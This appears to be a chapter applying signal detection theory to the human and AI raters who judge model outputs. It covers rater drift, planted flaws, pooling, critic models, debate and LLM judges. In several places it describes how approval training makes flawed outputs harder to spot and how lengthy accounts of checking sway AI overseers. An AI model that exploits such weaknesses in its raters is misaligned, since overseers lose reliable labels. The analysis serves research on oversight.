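Suppose a rater starts with a d′ of 1.5 and a c of 0. The table shows what a researcher would measure after each of three changes.

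| Change | H | F | Measured d′ | Measured c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 23% | 1.5 | 0 |
| The rater's threshold drops by 0.5 | 89% | 40% | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| All outputs look better by 0.5 | 89% | 40% | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Only flawed outputs look better, by 0.5 | 77% | 40% | 1.0 | −0.25 |

A more lenient rater and a more polished model produce the same approval rates. In the last row, c falls even though neither the rater's threshold nor the appearance of the sound outputs has changed.

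A team that blames a falling c on lenient raters is relying on this argument:

1. The measured c is lower than it was at an earlier date.
2. c is the distance between the rater's threshold and the midpoint of the average impressions that sound and flawed outputs make.
3. The midpoint has not moved.
4. Therefore, the threshold has moved down.

The first premise is a measurement and the second is a definition, but the third can be false, either because training changed the outputs or because the same outputs now impress raters more. For example, raters may have come to associate a confident tone with good answers.

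In *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, Witt, Taylor and colleagues demonstrated the second kind of failure with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which tails at the ends of a line make it look longer or shorter. Their simulated observers judged lines of 5 and 7 cm and always answered "long" when a line looked longer than 6 cm. The tails changed c but not d′, even though the observers' rule stayed the same. When the researchers removed the illusion and moved the threshold instead, both measures had values similar to those with the illusion. In several published experiments they list, researchers took a change in c as proof that people had changed how they decide, when what people perceived might have changed instead.

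Witt and colleagues make an exception for changes that affect only one class of items, arguing that such a change should appear in d′ and that c should then reflect the decision alone. This is true if researchers measure the threshold from the unchanged class, but not if they measure c from the midpoint between the classes. The midpoint moves half as far as the class that changed, which explains the −0.25 in the table. If only the flawed outputs have changed, z(H) alone shows whether the threshold moved, but a researcher would first have to know that the sound outputs still make the same impression on raters.

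A fall in d′ is also ambiguous, because a rater can seem less perceptive when only their threshold has become more erratic. Landy cites evidence that people's thresholds vary within a block of trials. If a rater's threshold varies from one output to the next with a standard deviation of 0.5, a true d′ of 1.5 will measure as 1.34.

### Judging old and new outputs on the same day

A developer can separate changes in the raters from changes in the outputs by saving outputs from each checkpoint (a stored version of the policy) and having raters judge them again later, mixed at random with new ones. Suppose that between two dates the raters' threshold drops by 0.3 and training makes flawed outputs look 0.5 better.

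| | Date 1 | Date 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs from checkpoint 1 | d′ = 1.5, c = 0 | d′ = 1.5, c = −0.30 |
| Outputs from checkpoint 2 | Don't exist yet | d′ = 1.0, c = −0.55 |

A team that judged only each date's new outputs would see c fall by 0.55 and might attribute it all to the raters. The frozen outputs show that the raters account for 0.30 of the fall. Changes in the outputs account for the other 0.25 and for the whole fall in d′.

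This subtraction assumes that the raters' shift was the same for both sets of outputs. Nobody could have judged checkpoint 2 on date 1, but judging its outputs again on a third date would test the assumption. If d′ then falls for checkpoint 2 but not for checkpoint 1, raters have become worse at spotting the newer kind of flaw. The simpler patterns are as follows:

| Frozen outputs, compared with their first judging | New outputs, compared with frozen ones on the same day | Likely explanation |
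|---|---|---|
| Same H and F | Higher F | The outputs changed |
| Higher H and F, same d′ | Same H and F | Raters lowered their threshold or are more easily impressed |
| Lower d′ | Same d′ | Raters became less sensitive, less attentive or more erratic |

In the second row, the frozen outputs show that the raters changed, but not whether their threshold or their impressions moved. Comparing frozen outputs that differ in a surface feature, such as how confident they sound, can separate the two. A lower threshold raises approval of all the outputs by the same amount, measured in units of noise. If raters have instead grown fonder of confident language, approval should rise most for the outputs that sound confident.

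Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, applied the same idea to products whose answers are continuously scored by a language model judge. If the scores fall, the product may have got worse or the judge may have got harsher. To tell which, Li has the current judge regularly re-score a fixed set of items that people have already labelled. The product can't affect those items, so any lasting change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels must come from the judge. When Li replaced the judge with a newer version, the method identified judge drift in all 60 runs. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, which also set off the alarm for a worse product, the method identified the cause correctly in 110 of 120 runs.

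Li's method has to be modified for human raters because it tracks only the average gap. Suppose half the frozen outputs are sound, and a rater's d′ falls from 1.5 to 0.75 while c stays at 0. The rater now approves more flawed outputs and rejects more sound ones. The two increases are equal, so the approval rate stays at 50% and the average gap doesn't change. To detect the drop in d′, a developer would have to track sound and flawed outputs separately.

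### Choosing what to freeze

A poor choice of frozen outputs can make raters appear to drift. Testing organizations often check for drift by having raters score old essays again. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) gives an example in which every essay has an even chance of a 1 or a 2 on rescoring, whatever its first score. If half the chosen essays first received a 1, the average score doesn't change. If 90% first received a 2, the average falls by 0.4 and the raters seem to have become stricter. If 80% first received a 1, it rises by 0.3 and they seem to have become more lenient.

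Preference projects run the same risk. If a developer sets aside outputs that raters approved and has them judged again later, some of them will have passed the first time by luck, so approval will fall even if the raters haven't changed. Choosing outputs with an answer key avoids this, because the key doesn't depend on the first verdict. Where there is no key, Donoghue and Sgammato recommend getting a second score for some essays at the original date. Researchers can then take all the essays that first received a certain score, such as a 2, and compare their later scores with the second scores from the original date. In simulations, only this kind of analysis detected drift reliably.

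Memory is a bigger problem with human raters than with Li's language model judge, since a person may recognize a striking answer months later. If the developer has kept the old checkpoint, they can use it to generate fresh outputs for the same prompts. These would come from the same distribution as the originals, but no rater would have seen them. They would need new entries in the answer key, which costs money.

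Newly generated answers from an old model may still look dated. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared answers from 18 models on 25 textual measures. Models differed most in how they opened and closed an answer and in their use of headers. Across releases from 2024 to 2026, each model's answers became more alike, while answers from different models grew further apart on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly. A rater who recognizes an old style may treat the answer as a test and read it more carefully. The rater would then appear as vigilant as ever on the frozen outputs while skimming the current ones.

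### Planted flaws

Another way to get an answer key is to take outputs known to be sound and introduce an error into some of them. Chen and colleagues used this approach in an experiment on AI overseers. Under every condition, each overseer judged both a correct recommendation and one that violated a single requirement for each of 19 requests, so differences between conditions couldn't come from easier questions.

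Chen and colleagues also recorded the overseers' reasons. When an overseer rejected a flawed recommendation, it named the violated requirement 98% of the time, so the high detection rate wasn't simply due to suspicion. When reviews didn't identify the restaurant, overseers cited that omission in about 60% of wrongful rejections. Asking human raters to mark the error they found would similarly show whether a rejection was a real detection or a lucky guess.

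Planted flaws may differ from the flaws that training produces. An editor who changes one figure in a sound answer may create a contradiction with the next paragraph. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training had removed many such contradictions from wrong answers. Planted flaws would then be too easy to spot, and raters' d′ on them would overstate their d′ on the model's own mistakes. Planted flaws can also be too hard to spot, for instance if the model's real errors usually come with vague or rambling prose and the edited answer is clearly written.

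Planted flaws are therefore better for tracking raters than for estimating how many flaws get through. If d′ on the same kind of planted flaw is steady while d′ on the model's own outputs falls, the outputs have probably become harder to judge. To estimate F for a new checkpoint, a developer needs flawed outputs from that checkpoint, found by people with more time, knowledge or tools than the raters. That sample still leaves out any flaw that those people also miss. A developer could also have a model write wrong answers and keep the most convincing ones, which would be closer to what training selects for.

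### Confidence ratings and the ROC curve

A moving threshold can look like a change in sensitivity when flawed and sound outputs have unequal spreads. Confidence ratings give enough points on the ROC curve to check for this. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 for sound outputs and 1.5 for flawed ones, and the means are 1.5 apart.

| Rater's threshold | z(H) | z(F) | d′ from this pair alone |
|---|---|---|---|
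| At the mean of sound outputs (strict) | 0 | −1.0 | 1.00 |
| Halfway between the means | 0.75 | −0.5 | 1.25 |
| At the mean of flawed outputs (lenient) | 1.5 | 0 | 1.50 |

A rater who only became more lenient would seem to have become 50% more sensitive. With confidence ratings, all three points come from one session and lie on a straight line with a slope of 1.5, the ratio of the two spreads. If the points later move along the same line, either the rater's thresholds have shifted or all outputs make a different impression. If the line itself moves, d′ has changed. Landy notes that ordinary regression is unsuitable for fitting the line because H and F both contain sampling error. Researchers instead find the curve and thresholds that make the observed ratings most likely.

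Maniscalco and Lau (2014) show in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data* that the slope may also reflect a difference between the two answers in how well people's confidence tracks their accuracy. A rater might know which rejections to doubt but have little idea which approvals to doubt. In simulations, this difference produced the same ROC curves as unequal spreads, and each explanation fitted data generated by the other. Researchers can check the slope by asking raters to be stricter in one session and more lenient in another, which gives several points on the curve without relying on confidence ratings.

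Maniscalco and Lau also developed meta-d′, a measure of how well confidence tracks accuracy. It compares confidence in correct verdicts with confidence in wrong ones. Suppose a rater with a d′ of 1.5 and a c of 0 reports high confidence whenever the impression is more than 0.75 from the threshold. This rater will be highly confident in 65% of correct verdicts and 29% of wrong ones. Suppose a second rater is equally accurate but is highly confident in 65% of correct verdicts and 50% of wrong ones. A rater who used the evidence ideally would show that pattern with a d′ of about 0.7, so the second rater's meta-d′ is about 0.7. Dividing this by the rater's actual d′ of 1.5 gives a ratio a little under one half.

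If meta-d′ falls while d′ holds steady, raters are as accurate as before but less able to tell which of their labels are wrong. A developer who gives more weight to confident labels would then amplify mistakes. The ratio meta-d′/d′ becomes unreliable as d′ approaches zero, as it can late in training, because a small error in d′ then changes the ratio greatly. If raters' pay rewards overconfidence, as it did in Wen and colleagues' study, meta-d′ would also partly measure how raters respond to the money.

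### Graded flaws and lapses

Researchers can learn more by varying how serious the flaw is. In a design that Landy describes for vision experiments, half the trials contain no signal and the other half contain signals of six different strengths in random order. A study of raters could likewise use sound outputs for half the trials and errors ranging from slight to glaring for the rest. The rater can't know the size of an error before finding it, so one threshold applies throughout. The result is a psychometric function, a curve showing how often the rater rejects an output with a flaw of size s:

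P(reject) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) · Φ((s − α)/β)

γ is roughly the share of sound outputs that the rater rejects. α is the flaw size at the middle of the curve, and a larger β makes the curve flatter. λ is the lapse rate, the share of even the most obvious flaws that the rater misses, perhaps because of a slip or a skipped paragraph.

Leaving out λ can make lapses in attention look like a large loss of ability. If a rater who catches 99.9% of glaring flaws starts approving 5% of outputs unread, the detection rate for those flaws falls to 95% and its z-score falls from 3.09 to 1.64. For a flaw that the rater used to catch half the time, the z-score falls by only 0.06. Inattention lowers the top of the curve, while a loss of sensitivity flattens it or moves it towards larger flaws. If γ and the whole curve rise together, the rater has probably become stricter.

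*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses a similar curve to study when language models decide to act. It gives each question an evidence score and plots how often the model says yes. The slope of the curve corresponds to d′, and the point where it crosses from no to yes corresponds to c.

In *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (Jepsen and Jensen, 2026), 92 people listened to speech recordings cleaned up by four AI systems. In one test they heard three recordings, two of them identical, and had to pick the odd one out. They were right 70% of the time, when guessing would give 33%, and beat chance for every pair of systems. In a separate preference test, they had no clear favourite among three of the four systems. The researchers fitted a psychometric function to the results of the first test without a lapse rate, so their curve assumes that everyone notices a large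 enough difference. That is optimistic for an online study, where researchers can't control listeners' attention.

Measuring what raters can detect separately from what they prefer would also help with the question left open by OpenAI's sycophantic update. Raters could first say which of two answers they prefer and later, in a separate session, say which one flatters the user. If they can identify the flattery and still prefer it, their sensitivity is fine and the developer needs a different instruction or a different reward. If they can't identify it, stricter instructions would do little good.

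Measuring a full psychometric function takes many judgments. An adaptive staircase needs fewer because it chooses each flaw according to the rater's previous answers. In a common version, the next flaw is smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after any mistake. The staircase settles where the chance of two correct answers in a row is one half, so each answer is right 71% of the time (the square root of one half). Raters should choose between a sound and a flawed version, because with single outputs someone who rejected everything would drive the staircase down to invisible flaws. On pairs, 71% corresponds to a d′ of 0.77, and the staircase finds the flaw size at which a rater has that sensitivity. If that size grows from month to month, the rater is getting worse. The method requires a large stock of flawed outputs whose difficulty is already known, and the size of a flaw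 in text is harder to adjust than the brightness of a light.

Catch trials are simpler and estimate the lapse rate directly, because they contain flaws so obvious that anyone who is reading will reject the output. A short run gives an imprecise estimate. A rater who passes all 20 trials in a run could still be missing up to 14% of obvious flaws, at the 95% confidence level. Catch trials also don't measure whether raters notice subtle flaws, so a project that uses only them could keep attentive raters who are easy to fool.

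### Announcing a different base rate

A developer can also test whether d′ and c respond as they should. The developer tells one group of raters that about half the outputs are flawed and another that about a fifth are, then has both groups judge the same kind of outputs. If both kinds of mistake were equally bad, a rater with a d′ of 1.5 who used this information perfectly would have a c of 0 in the first group and −0.92 in the second. d′ should be the same in both. If it differs, the two classes may have unequal spreads, or raters who expect few flaws may be reading less carefully. If c is the same in both groups, the raters may have ignored what they were told.

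A shift smaller than 0.92 wouldn't be evidence against the method, because Landy reports that people usually move their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough. To avoid misleading raters, a developer can actually change the mix of outputs between sessions and calculate d′ and c only from a matched set that appears in both.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, ran a similar check on language models that judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI system. Before post-training (the stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant), the models adjusted too little to a stated base rate, and afterwards most adjusted too much. Post-training also lowered d′ by an average of 0.34. The models' internal states often contained the information needed for the right answer even when the answer was wrong. Researchers can't examine raters' internal states, so they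 have to infer what a rater noticed from judgments and stated reasons.

Laubrock also found models that ranked the texts in the wrong order, with a d′ below zero, and points out that a bias towards one answer can't cause this. Such a bias therefore can't explain the negative d′ of Wen and colleagues' raters on answers to reading questions either.

### How many judgments it takes

The uncertainty in d′ depends on how many sound and flawed outputs the rater judges, n_S and n_F. If the judgments are independent, its variance is approximately

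Var(d′) = H(1 − H) / [n_S · φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [n_F · φ(z(F))²]

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. For a rater with a d′ of 1.5 and a c of 0, each term is 1.93 divided by the number of outputs. With 240 sound and 240 flawed outputs, d′ has a standard error of 0.13.

Suppose a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in d′ from 1.5 to 1.0 between two checkpoints, using a test with a 5% false alarm rate. The fall must then be about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. If only the flawed outputs have changed, the formula gives 232 of each kind per checkpoint, so 240 is a sensible target. Detecting a fall of 0.25 takes about 940 of each. The criterion c has half the standard error, so 250 of each are enough to detect a shift of 0.25.

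Finding enough flawed outputs may take more work than judging them. When 5% of outputs are flawed, a developer has to check about 4,800 against the answer key to find 240. Detecting a small difference in a comparison also takes many judgments. Lee calculates that it takes about 730 independent judgments to have a 90% chance of telling a 56% win rate from an even split. A team looking for the point where raters do no better than chance on pairs of sound and flawed outputs would need at least that many pairs near that point.

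Real judgments are rarely independent, and Lee notes that dependence can only make differences harder to detect. If five raters judge each output and any two of their verdicts have a correlation of 0.3, the five judgments count as only about 2.3 independent ones. So 240 judgments of 48 flawed outputs would count as about 109. Adding outputs is better than adding raters per output, unless the developer also needs to compare the raters with one another.

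The usual correction for rates of 0 or 1, adding half a judgment to every cell, can make a rater seem to drift when the samples differ in size. A rater who catches all of 20 flawed outputs gets an F of 2.4% after the correction. One who catches all of 200 gets 0.25%, which raises d′ by 0.83 even though both records are perfect. Raters who catch every flaw need harder items. The AI overseers that Chen and colleagues tested caught nearly every error, and with 57 flawed recommendations in each condition, the correction capped the detection z-score at 2.38, so the experiment couldn't have detected any improvement beyond that.

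Pooling the labels of different raters causes another error. If half the raters have a c of −0.75, the other half have a c of 0.75 and everyone has a d′ of 1.5, the pooled labels give a d′ of only 1.15. A multilevel model avoids this by giving each rater j a separate sensitivity and criterion:

z(chance of approval) = −cⱼ + d′ⱼ · x

where x is ½ for a sound output and −½ for a flawed one. The model treats the raters as a sample from a larger group, so it pulls the estimate for someone with ten judgments towards the group's average and leaves the estimate for someone with a thousand almost unchanged. Researchers can add terms for the date, the checkpoint and the individual output to estimate how much of a change all the raters share. The model also copes with rates of 0 and 1 without a separate correction.

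Checking for drift frequently can lead to false alarms. Li tested the common practice of repeating a 5% significance test every time a new score arrives, and it raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing ever changed. A team can instead fix its testing dates in advance and use a stricter threshold at each one, or use sequential tests like Li's, which keep the overall risk of a false alarm below a chosen level however often the team checks.

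### What essay scoring has found

Testing organizations have tracked raters for decades, and drift is common. Park reviews several early studies. One from 1990 found unstable strictness in two of three grading periods. A 1991 study followed people who rated dramatic performances for a month and found significant changes regardless of their expertise. A 2000 study found differences in strictness on each of seven rating days.

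Raters don't always drift in the same direction. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, followed essay raters over five periods and found that they drifted towards the group's average strictness. In the example with thresholds at −0.75 and 0.75, such convergence would raise the pooled d′ from 1.15 to as much as 1.5 without making any rater more sensitive, so anyone who looked only at the pooled labels would mistake it for improvement.

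The scoring industry checks raters with essays that experts have already scored. Measurement Incorporated's *The Quest for Consistency* describes using these "validity responses", and rescoring a rater's other essays when the rater did poorly on them. The company's own results suggest that drift can be kept small. Its *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that mathematics scoring was fairly stable in a large testing programme. Raters became slightly stricter on short English answers, and on essays they became slightly stricter or moderately more lenient, depending on the trait being scored. The combined effect on a student's result was less than one point on scales with ranges of 432 to 582 points.

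These methods can be used in preference projects, but rater drift may do more harm there. Old essays remain a fair sample of what raters will see next because students don't adjust their essays to each rater's latest scores. Training does adjust a policy to its raters, so a frozen set of outputs becomes less representative with every round. A small shift in an essay rater's standard changes a few scores, but a small shift that favours one kind of output can change everything a model writes.

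## Helping, training and replacing raters

A developer who finds that raters are missing flaws can train them, pool their judgments, give them AI help or replace them with an AI judge. Each of these might raise d′ or only make the judging stricter. Even a gain in d′ on today's outputs may shrink once the policy trains against the improved raters.

A remedy that only moves the rater's threshold does little for preference training. A stricter rater who compares two outputs still picks the same winner. When raters approve or reject individual outputs, raising the threshold by k lowers every output's score by about the same amount. In the earlier model of training against a fixed rater, the weight on each output becomes exp(t(u − k)), which equals exp(−tk) · exp(tu). The factor exp(−tk) is the same for every output, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one, and ideal training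 produces the same policy.

The rater's approval threshold matters if the developer trains directly on approved outputs. With a d′ of 1.5 and equal numbers of sound and flawed outputs, raising the threshold c from 0 to 0.4 cuts the flawed share of approved outputs from 23% to 16%, but the rater then rejects 36% of sound outputs instead of 23%.

### Better judgment or more suspicion

Misinformation researchers have extensively tested whether people can learn to spot falsehoods. *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, by Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, reports that more than a million people have played *Bad News*, a free browser game. In the game, players spread fake news and learn tricks such as impersonation, conspiracy theories and emotional language. The game draws on inoculation theory, which holds that a weak dose of manipulation prepares people to resist a stronger one. In early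 studies, people rated fake headlines as less reliable after playing.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, used ROC curves to reanalyse five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. Where the true and fake headlines were comparable, the games did not improve discrimination. Players called more headlines false, both true and fake. If believing a headline counts as approval, c rose and d′ stayed the same. As with raters, this could mean that players' thresholds had moved or that all headlines now looked less credible to them.

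The mix of items in such studies can hide the problem. One well-known experiment used 18 false posts and only 3 true ones. With that mix, a person with a d′ of 1.5 whose c rose from 0 to 0.4 would go from 77% to 84% correct without getting better at telling true from false.

*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports that four teams of psychology students repeated that experiment with 24 false posts and 8 true ones. Players' belief in false posts fell by 0.58 standard deviations and their belief in true posts by 0.51. The area under the ROC curve did not change, and the data favoured "no effect" over an improvement by about eight to one. However, one of the four teams found a slightly larger drop for false posts.

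A study of 1,002 people in India found that discrimination improved by 0.45 standard deviations. However, everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the study with 150 Indian participants, swapped the two sets for about half of them, and found no significant gain in discrimination. Each test had only two true headlines, so the measure was coarse. A developer could easily repeat the first study's mistake by testing raters on one batch of outputs before training and a different batch afterwards. To avoid this, the developer should swap the batches for half the raters.

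Proponents of inoculation have since replied with *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, says the case for inoculation is now stronger but notes that the experiments all came from one extended research group. If their fake items shared unrealistic giveaways, participants could have learned to spot those, and the experiments would not be independent evidence because they would all have the same flaw.

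*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a separate synthesis of 30 experiments with 30,530 participants, reaches the opposite conclusion about inoculation. In those experiments, inoculation and media literacy training made people's criterion stricter but did not improve their discrimination. Paying people improved discrimination without changing the criterion.

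The dispute is unresolved, but any benefit of the game is probably small. Apart from the Indian study, no gain in discrimination that Seabrooke and colleagues list exceeds 0.20 standard deviations, while some shifts towards suspicion are several times larger. The result for payment suggests that people often have evidence they don't bother to use. Paying raters for accuracy may therefore help more than teaching them warning signs, although such pay becomes less effective as flaws become rare.

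Practice with feedback is more promising than warnings. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024), people played a game meant to help them resist misinformation. Some players then rated a set of posts and learned after each one whether they were right. A week later, these players trusted false posts less and real posts more than people who had only played the game. General suspicion can't explain this, because it would have lowered trust in both.

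Part of the gain may come from how people used the scale. In the first experiment, players received praise only for ratings near its ends. Higham warns that differences in average ratings reflect both discernment and where people place their response criteria. Someone who learns to answer 1 and 7 instead of 3 and 5 widens the gap in average ratings from 2 points to 6 without sorting any post differently, and the ROC curve stays the same. In Leder and colleagues' later experiments inside the live game, ROC analysis showed small gains with feedback, of 0.06 to 0.19 standard deviations. In one of those experiments, suspicion rose by 0.16 with feedback and 0.35 without it. The synthesis of 30 experiments found no significant effect of feedback, so the evidence for it is also mixed.

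A feedback exercise for raters needs sound outputs as well as flawed ones, because people who practise only on flawed outputs can succeed by rejecting everything. It also needs outputs from the current policy, because training changes which errors the policy makes. Once raters learn to catch invented quotations, their ratings will train the policy to stop inventing them, and practice at catching them will then be of little use.

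### Pooling several raters

Another option is to have m people judge the same output and average their impressions. Suppose that, among outputs of one class, each impression has a variance of 1 and any two raters' impressions have a correlation of ρ. The average then has a variance of (1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m. Sound and flawed outputs are still d′ apart on average, so dividing by the new standard deviation gives

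pooled d′ = d′ · √( m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) ).

As m grows, this approaches d′/√ρ but never exceeds it. The table shows how many times the sensitivity of one rater the group achieves.

| Raters | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.22 |
| 9 | 3.00 | 1.73 | 1.34 |
| 25 | 5.00 | 1.89 | 1.39 |
| No limit | No limit | 2.00 | 1.41 |

With a d′ of 1.5 and an unbiased threshold, one rater is right 77% of the time. Nine independent raters would be right 99% of the time, but if their errors correlate at ρ = 0.25, they reach only 90%, and adding more raters can't raise that above 93%. A majority vote gains less than these figures suggest, because it discards how strong each rater's impression was.

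Raters' errors are correlated whenever some outputs look better to everyone than others of the same class. In the worked example of training against a fixed rater, the apparent quality of the flawed outputs had a variance of 1, equal to the variance of each rater's own noise, so ρ is 0.5 for those outputs. Averaging ratings cannot expose a flaw that all the raters overlook. Recruiting raters who make different mistakes helps more than recruiting many similar ones. For example, five raters with a ρ of 0.1 do as well as 25 with a ρ of 0.25.

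Pooling also increases the fitted reward scores, which developers could miss. In the same worked example, averaging nine raters' judgments cuts their individual noise to a third. Their choices between outputs become more one-sided, so the fitted scores roughly triple. If the developer doesn't change the penalty weight λ, the optimization pressure t triples too. A policy that would have stopped at t = 1, while the share of sound outputs was still rising, instead goes past the peak to t = 3. That share happens to be 75% at both points, but a single rater would approve 94% of the flawed outputs at t = 3, compared with 57% at t = 1. Pooling makes each label more accurate, but the labels still measure how convincing an output looks.

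### Advice compared with a second opinion

An AI system can serve as one of the pooled judges or as an adviser whose answer the person sees before deciding. *Beyond AI advice* compares these arrangements on ten datasets, with over 41,000 human judgments of skin lesions, deepfake videos, news headlines and other material. In the pooled arrangement, a person and an AI system judge each case separately, and a second person breaks any tie.

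If people are right with probability p and the AI system with probability q, and their mistakes are independent, the tiebreaking method is right with probability

pq + p²(1 − q) + (1 − p)qp.

For advice, let H be the chance that a person who disagrees with correct advice adopts it, and F the chance of adopting incorrect advice. Assuming that people never change an answer that the AI system agrees with, the final answer is right with probability

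pq + p(1 − q)(1 − F) + (1 − p)qH.

The tiebreaking method was more accurate in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. When advice contradicted people's own answers, they adopted it only 34% of the time if it was correct and 20% of the time if it was incorrect. If we use those rates as H and F in the formulas, and assume people are right 70% of the time and the AI system 80%, tiebreaking gives 83% accuracy, while advice gives 75%, which is worse than the AI system alone.

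Those two adoption rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of 0.63, so the people taking advice were poor at telling good advice from bad and too reluctant to accept either. The tiebreakers sided with the AI system 71% of the time when it was right and 53% when it was wrong, which gives a d′ of 0.48 and a c of −0.31. They were only slightly better at telling good advice from bad, and most of their advantage came from a more lenient criterion, which helped because the AI system was right in about 62% of these disagreements. These values are approximate because they come from averages over very different tasks.

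Adding explanations did not reliably solve the problems with advice. Tiebreaking was more accurate than explained advice in 11 of 16 comparisons and clearly less accurate in three, all involving fake hotel reviews, which people could barely detect on their own. Tiebreaking also takes extra labor, since between 22% and 49% of cases needed a second person, depending on the dataset.

The practical lesson for preference training is to have raters work out their own answer before they see the model's, when possible. A rater can do this for a diagnosis or a calculation, but not for a poem or a long report, where the rater has to judge the output itself.

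### Critiques and false complaints

For longer outputs, a model can point out possible flaws for the rater to judge. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to write critiques of summaries, which helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained critic models for computer code. These caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

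Counting the flaws a critic finds can't show whether it improves d′, because its false complaints lead raters to reject sound outputs. Suppose a rater with a d′ of 1.5 and a c of 0 uses a critic that exposes half of the flaws the rater would have missed. F falls from 23% to 11%, but the effect on d′ depends on how many sound outputs the rater now rejects because of false complaints.

| Sound outputs lost to false complaints, as a share of those once approved | H | d′ | c |
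|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 1.96 | 0.23 |
| 10% | 70% | 1.72 | 0.35 |
| 30% | 54% | 1.31 | 0.55 |

The break-even point is about 20%. Beyond it, the rater catches more flaws than before but is worse at telling sound outputs from flawed ones. A trial of a critic therefore needs to include sound outputs, and the researchers should count how often a false complaint changes the rater's verdict.

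### Arguments on both sides

Debate is meant to limit false complaints by having a second model answer them, and it works if true claims are easier to defend than false ones. Most experiments compare it with a single adviser who is right half the time. Real models are right much more often, and raters know it, so they may accept the model's answer when they are unsure.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested two simple kinds of help under those conditions. In the first study, 192 people answered questions about law, medicine and Lojban (a constructed language) after questioning a language model. They knew the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Its direct answers were correct for exactly three of each person's four questions. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

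People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after questioning the model, still below the model's own 75%. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The arguments helped when the model was wrong, and Recchia and colleagues saw no matching loss when it was right. If there was none, the four-point difference means people accepted about 16 percentage points fewer wrong answers. That would be a gain in sensitivity, but the analysis was exploratory.

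The second study gave people far more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research on each. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning. Half also got a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer. The list didn't help, as people who had it were right 73% of the time and the others 74%. Both groups grew more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them, even when those answers were wrong.

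Comparing people with the model alone is a fair test of whether their help improves the final answer, but a poor test of how well they rate answers. Someone who accepted every answer would score 75% in these studies with a d′ of zero. Their labels would be useless for training because right and wrong answers would get the same label. People in the first study did better than this in one respect, moving about twice as far towards the model's answer, in log-odds, when it was right as when it was wrong.

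Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment in which people with a chatbot had outperformed both unaided people and the chatbot alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to be right. Some of the chatbot users' success may have come from people who relied on their own knowledge when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. That strategy stops working once the model can answer nearly every question the rater can.

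Training could also weaken another successful strategy. In the first study, people who overcame a wrong answer from the model often did so by getting the model to contradict itself. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training for approval made wrong arguments more consistent, so raters who rely on contradictions would lose much of their advantage over a model trained this way.

### AI judges

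A developer can also replace the rater with a language model, which is cheap, doesn't get tired and keeps the same parameters until someone changes them. In the restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues, five language models judged a correct and a flawed recommendation for each of 19 requests. Each recommendation appeared with one of four levels of detail about how the recommender had checked its work: none, a four-step summary, a seven-step account, or an eight-step account that also claimed to have rechecked the requirement that the flawed recommendation broke. In half the conditions, each customer review carried the name of the restaurant it described. Three runs of every combination produced 4,551 usable judgments.

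The table below shows pooled results from the five models for reviews without restaurant names. It reverses the sign of Chen and colleagues' c so that a higher value is stricter, as it is for raters.

| Account of the checking | Flawed recommendations rejected | Correct recommendations rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | 0.94 |
| Four steps | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | 1.12 |
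| Seven steps | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | 1.59 |
| Eight steps, with a recheck | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | 1.58 |

The overseers' accuracy fell from 80% with no account to 70% with the seven-step account, entirely because they rejected more correct recommendations. On 1,000 recommendations, half of them correct, they would make 300 mistakes instead of 202. The seven-step account would be worth using only if missing an error did about 15 times as much harm as rejecting a correct recommendation.

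Adding restaurant names to the reviews cut the odds of a wrongful rejection by about two thirds and eliminated complaints that reviews couldn't be matched to restaurants. But wrongful rejections still rose with the length of the account, from 25% to 65% in the most susceptible model. In about half of the remaining cases, the overseer rejected a restaurant because no review confirmed one of the requirements. The accounts hardly affected two of the five models, so a developer could avoid much of the problem by testing several judges on work known to be good.

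Filtering by confidence would not have helped with the worst overseer. Its average confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. Another model's confidence was almost 16 points lower for wrong rejections than for correct acceptances.

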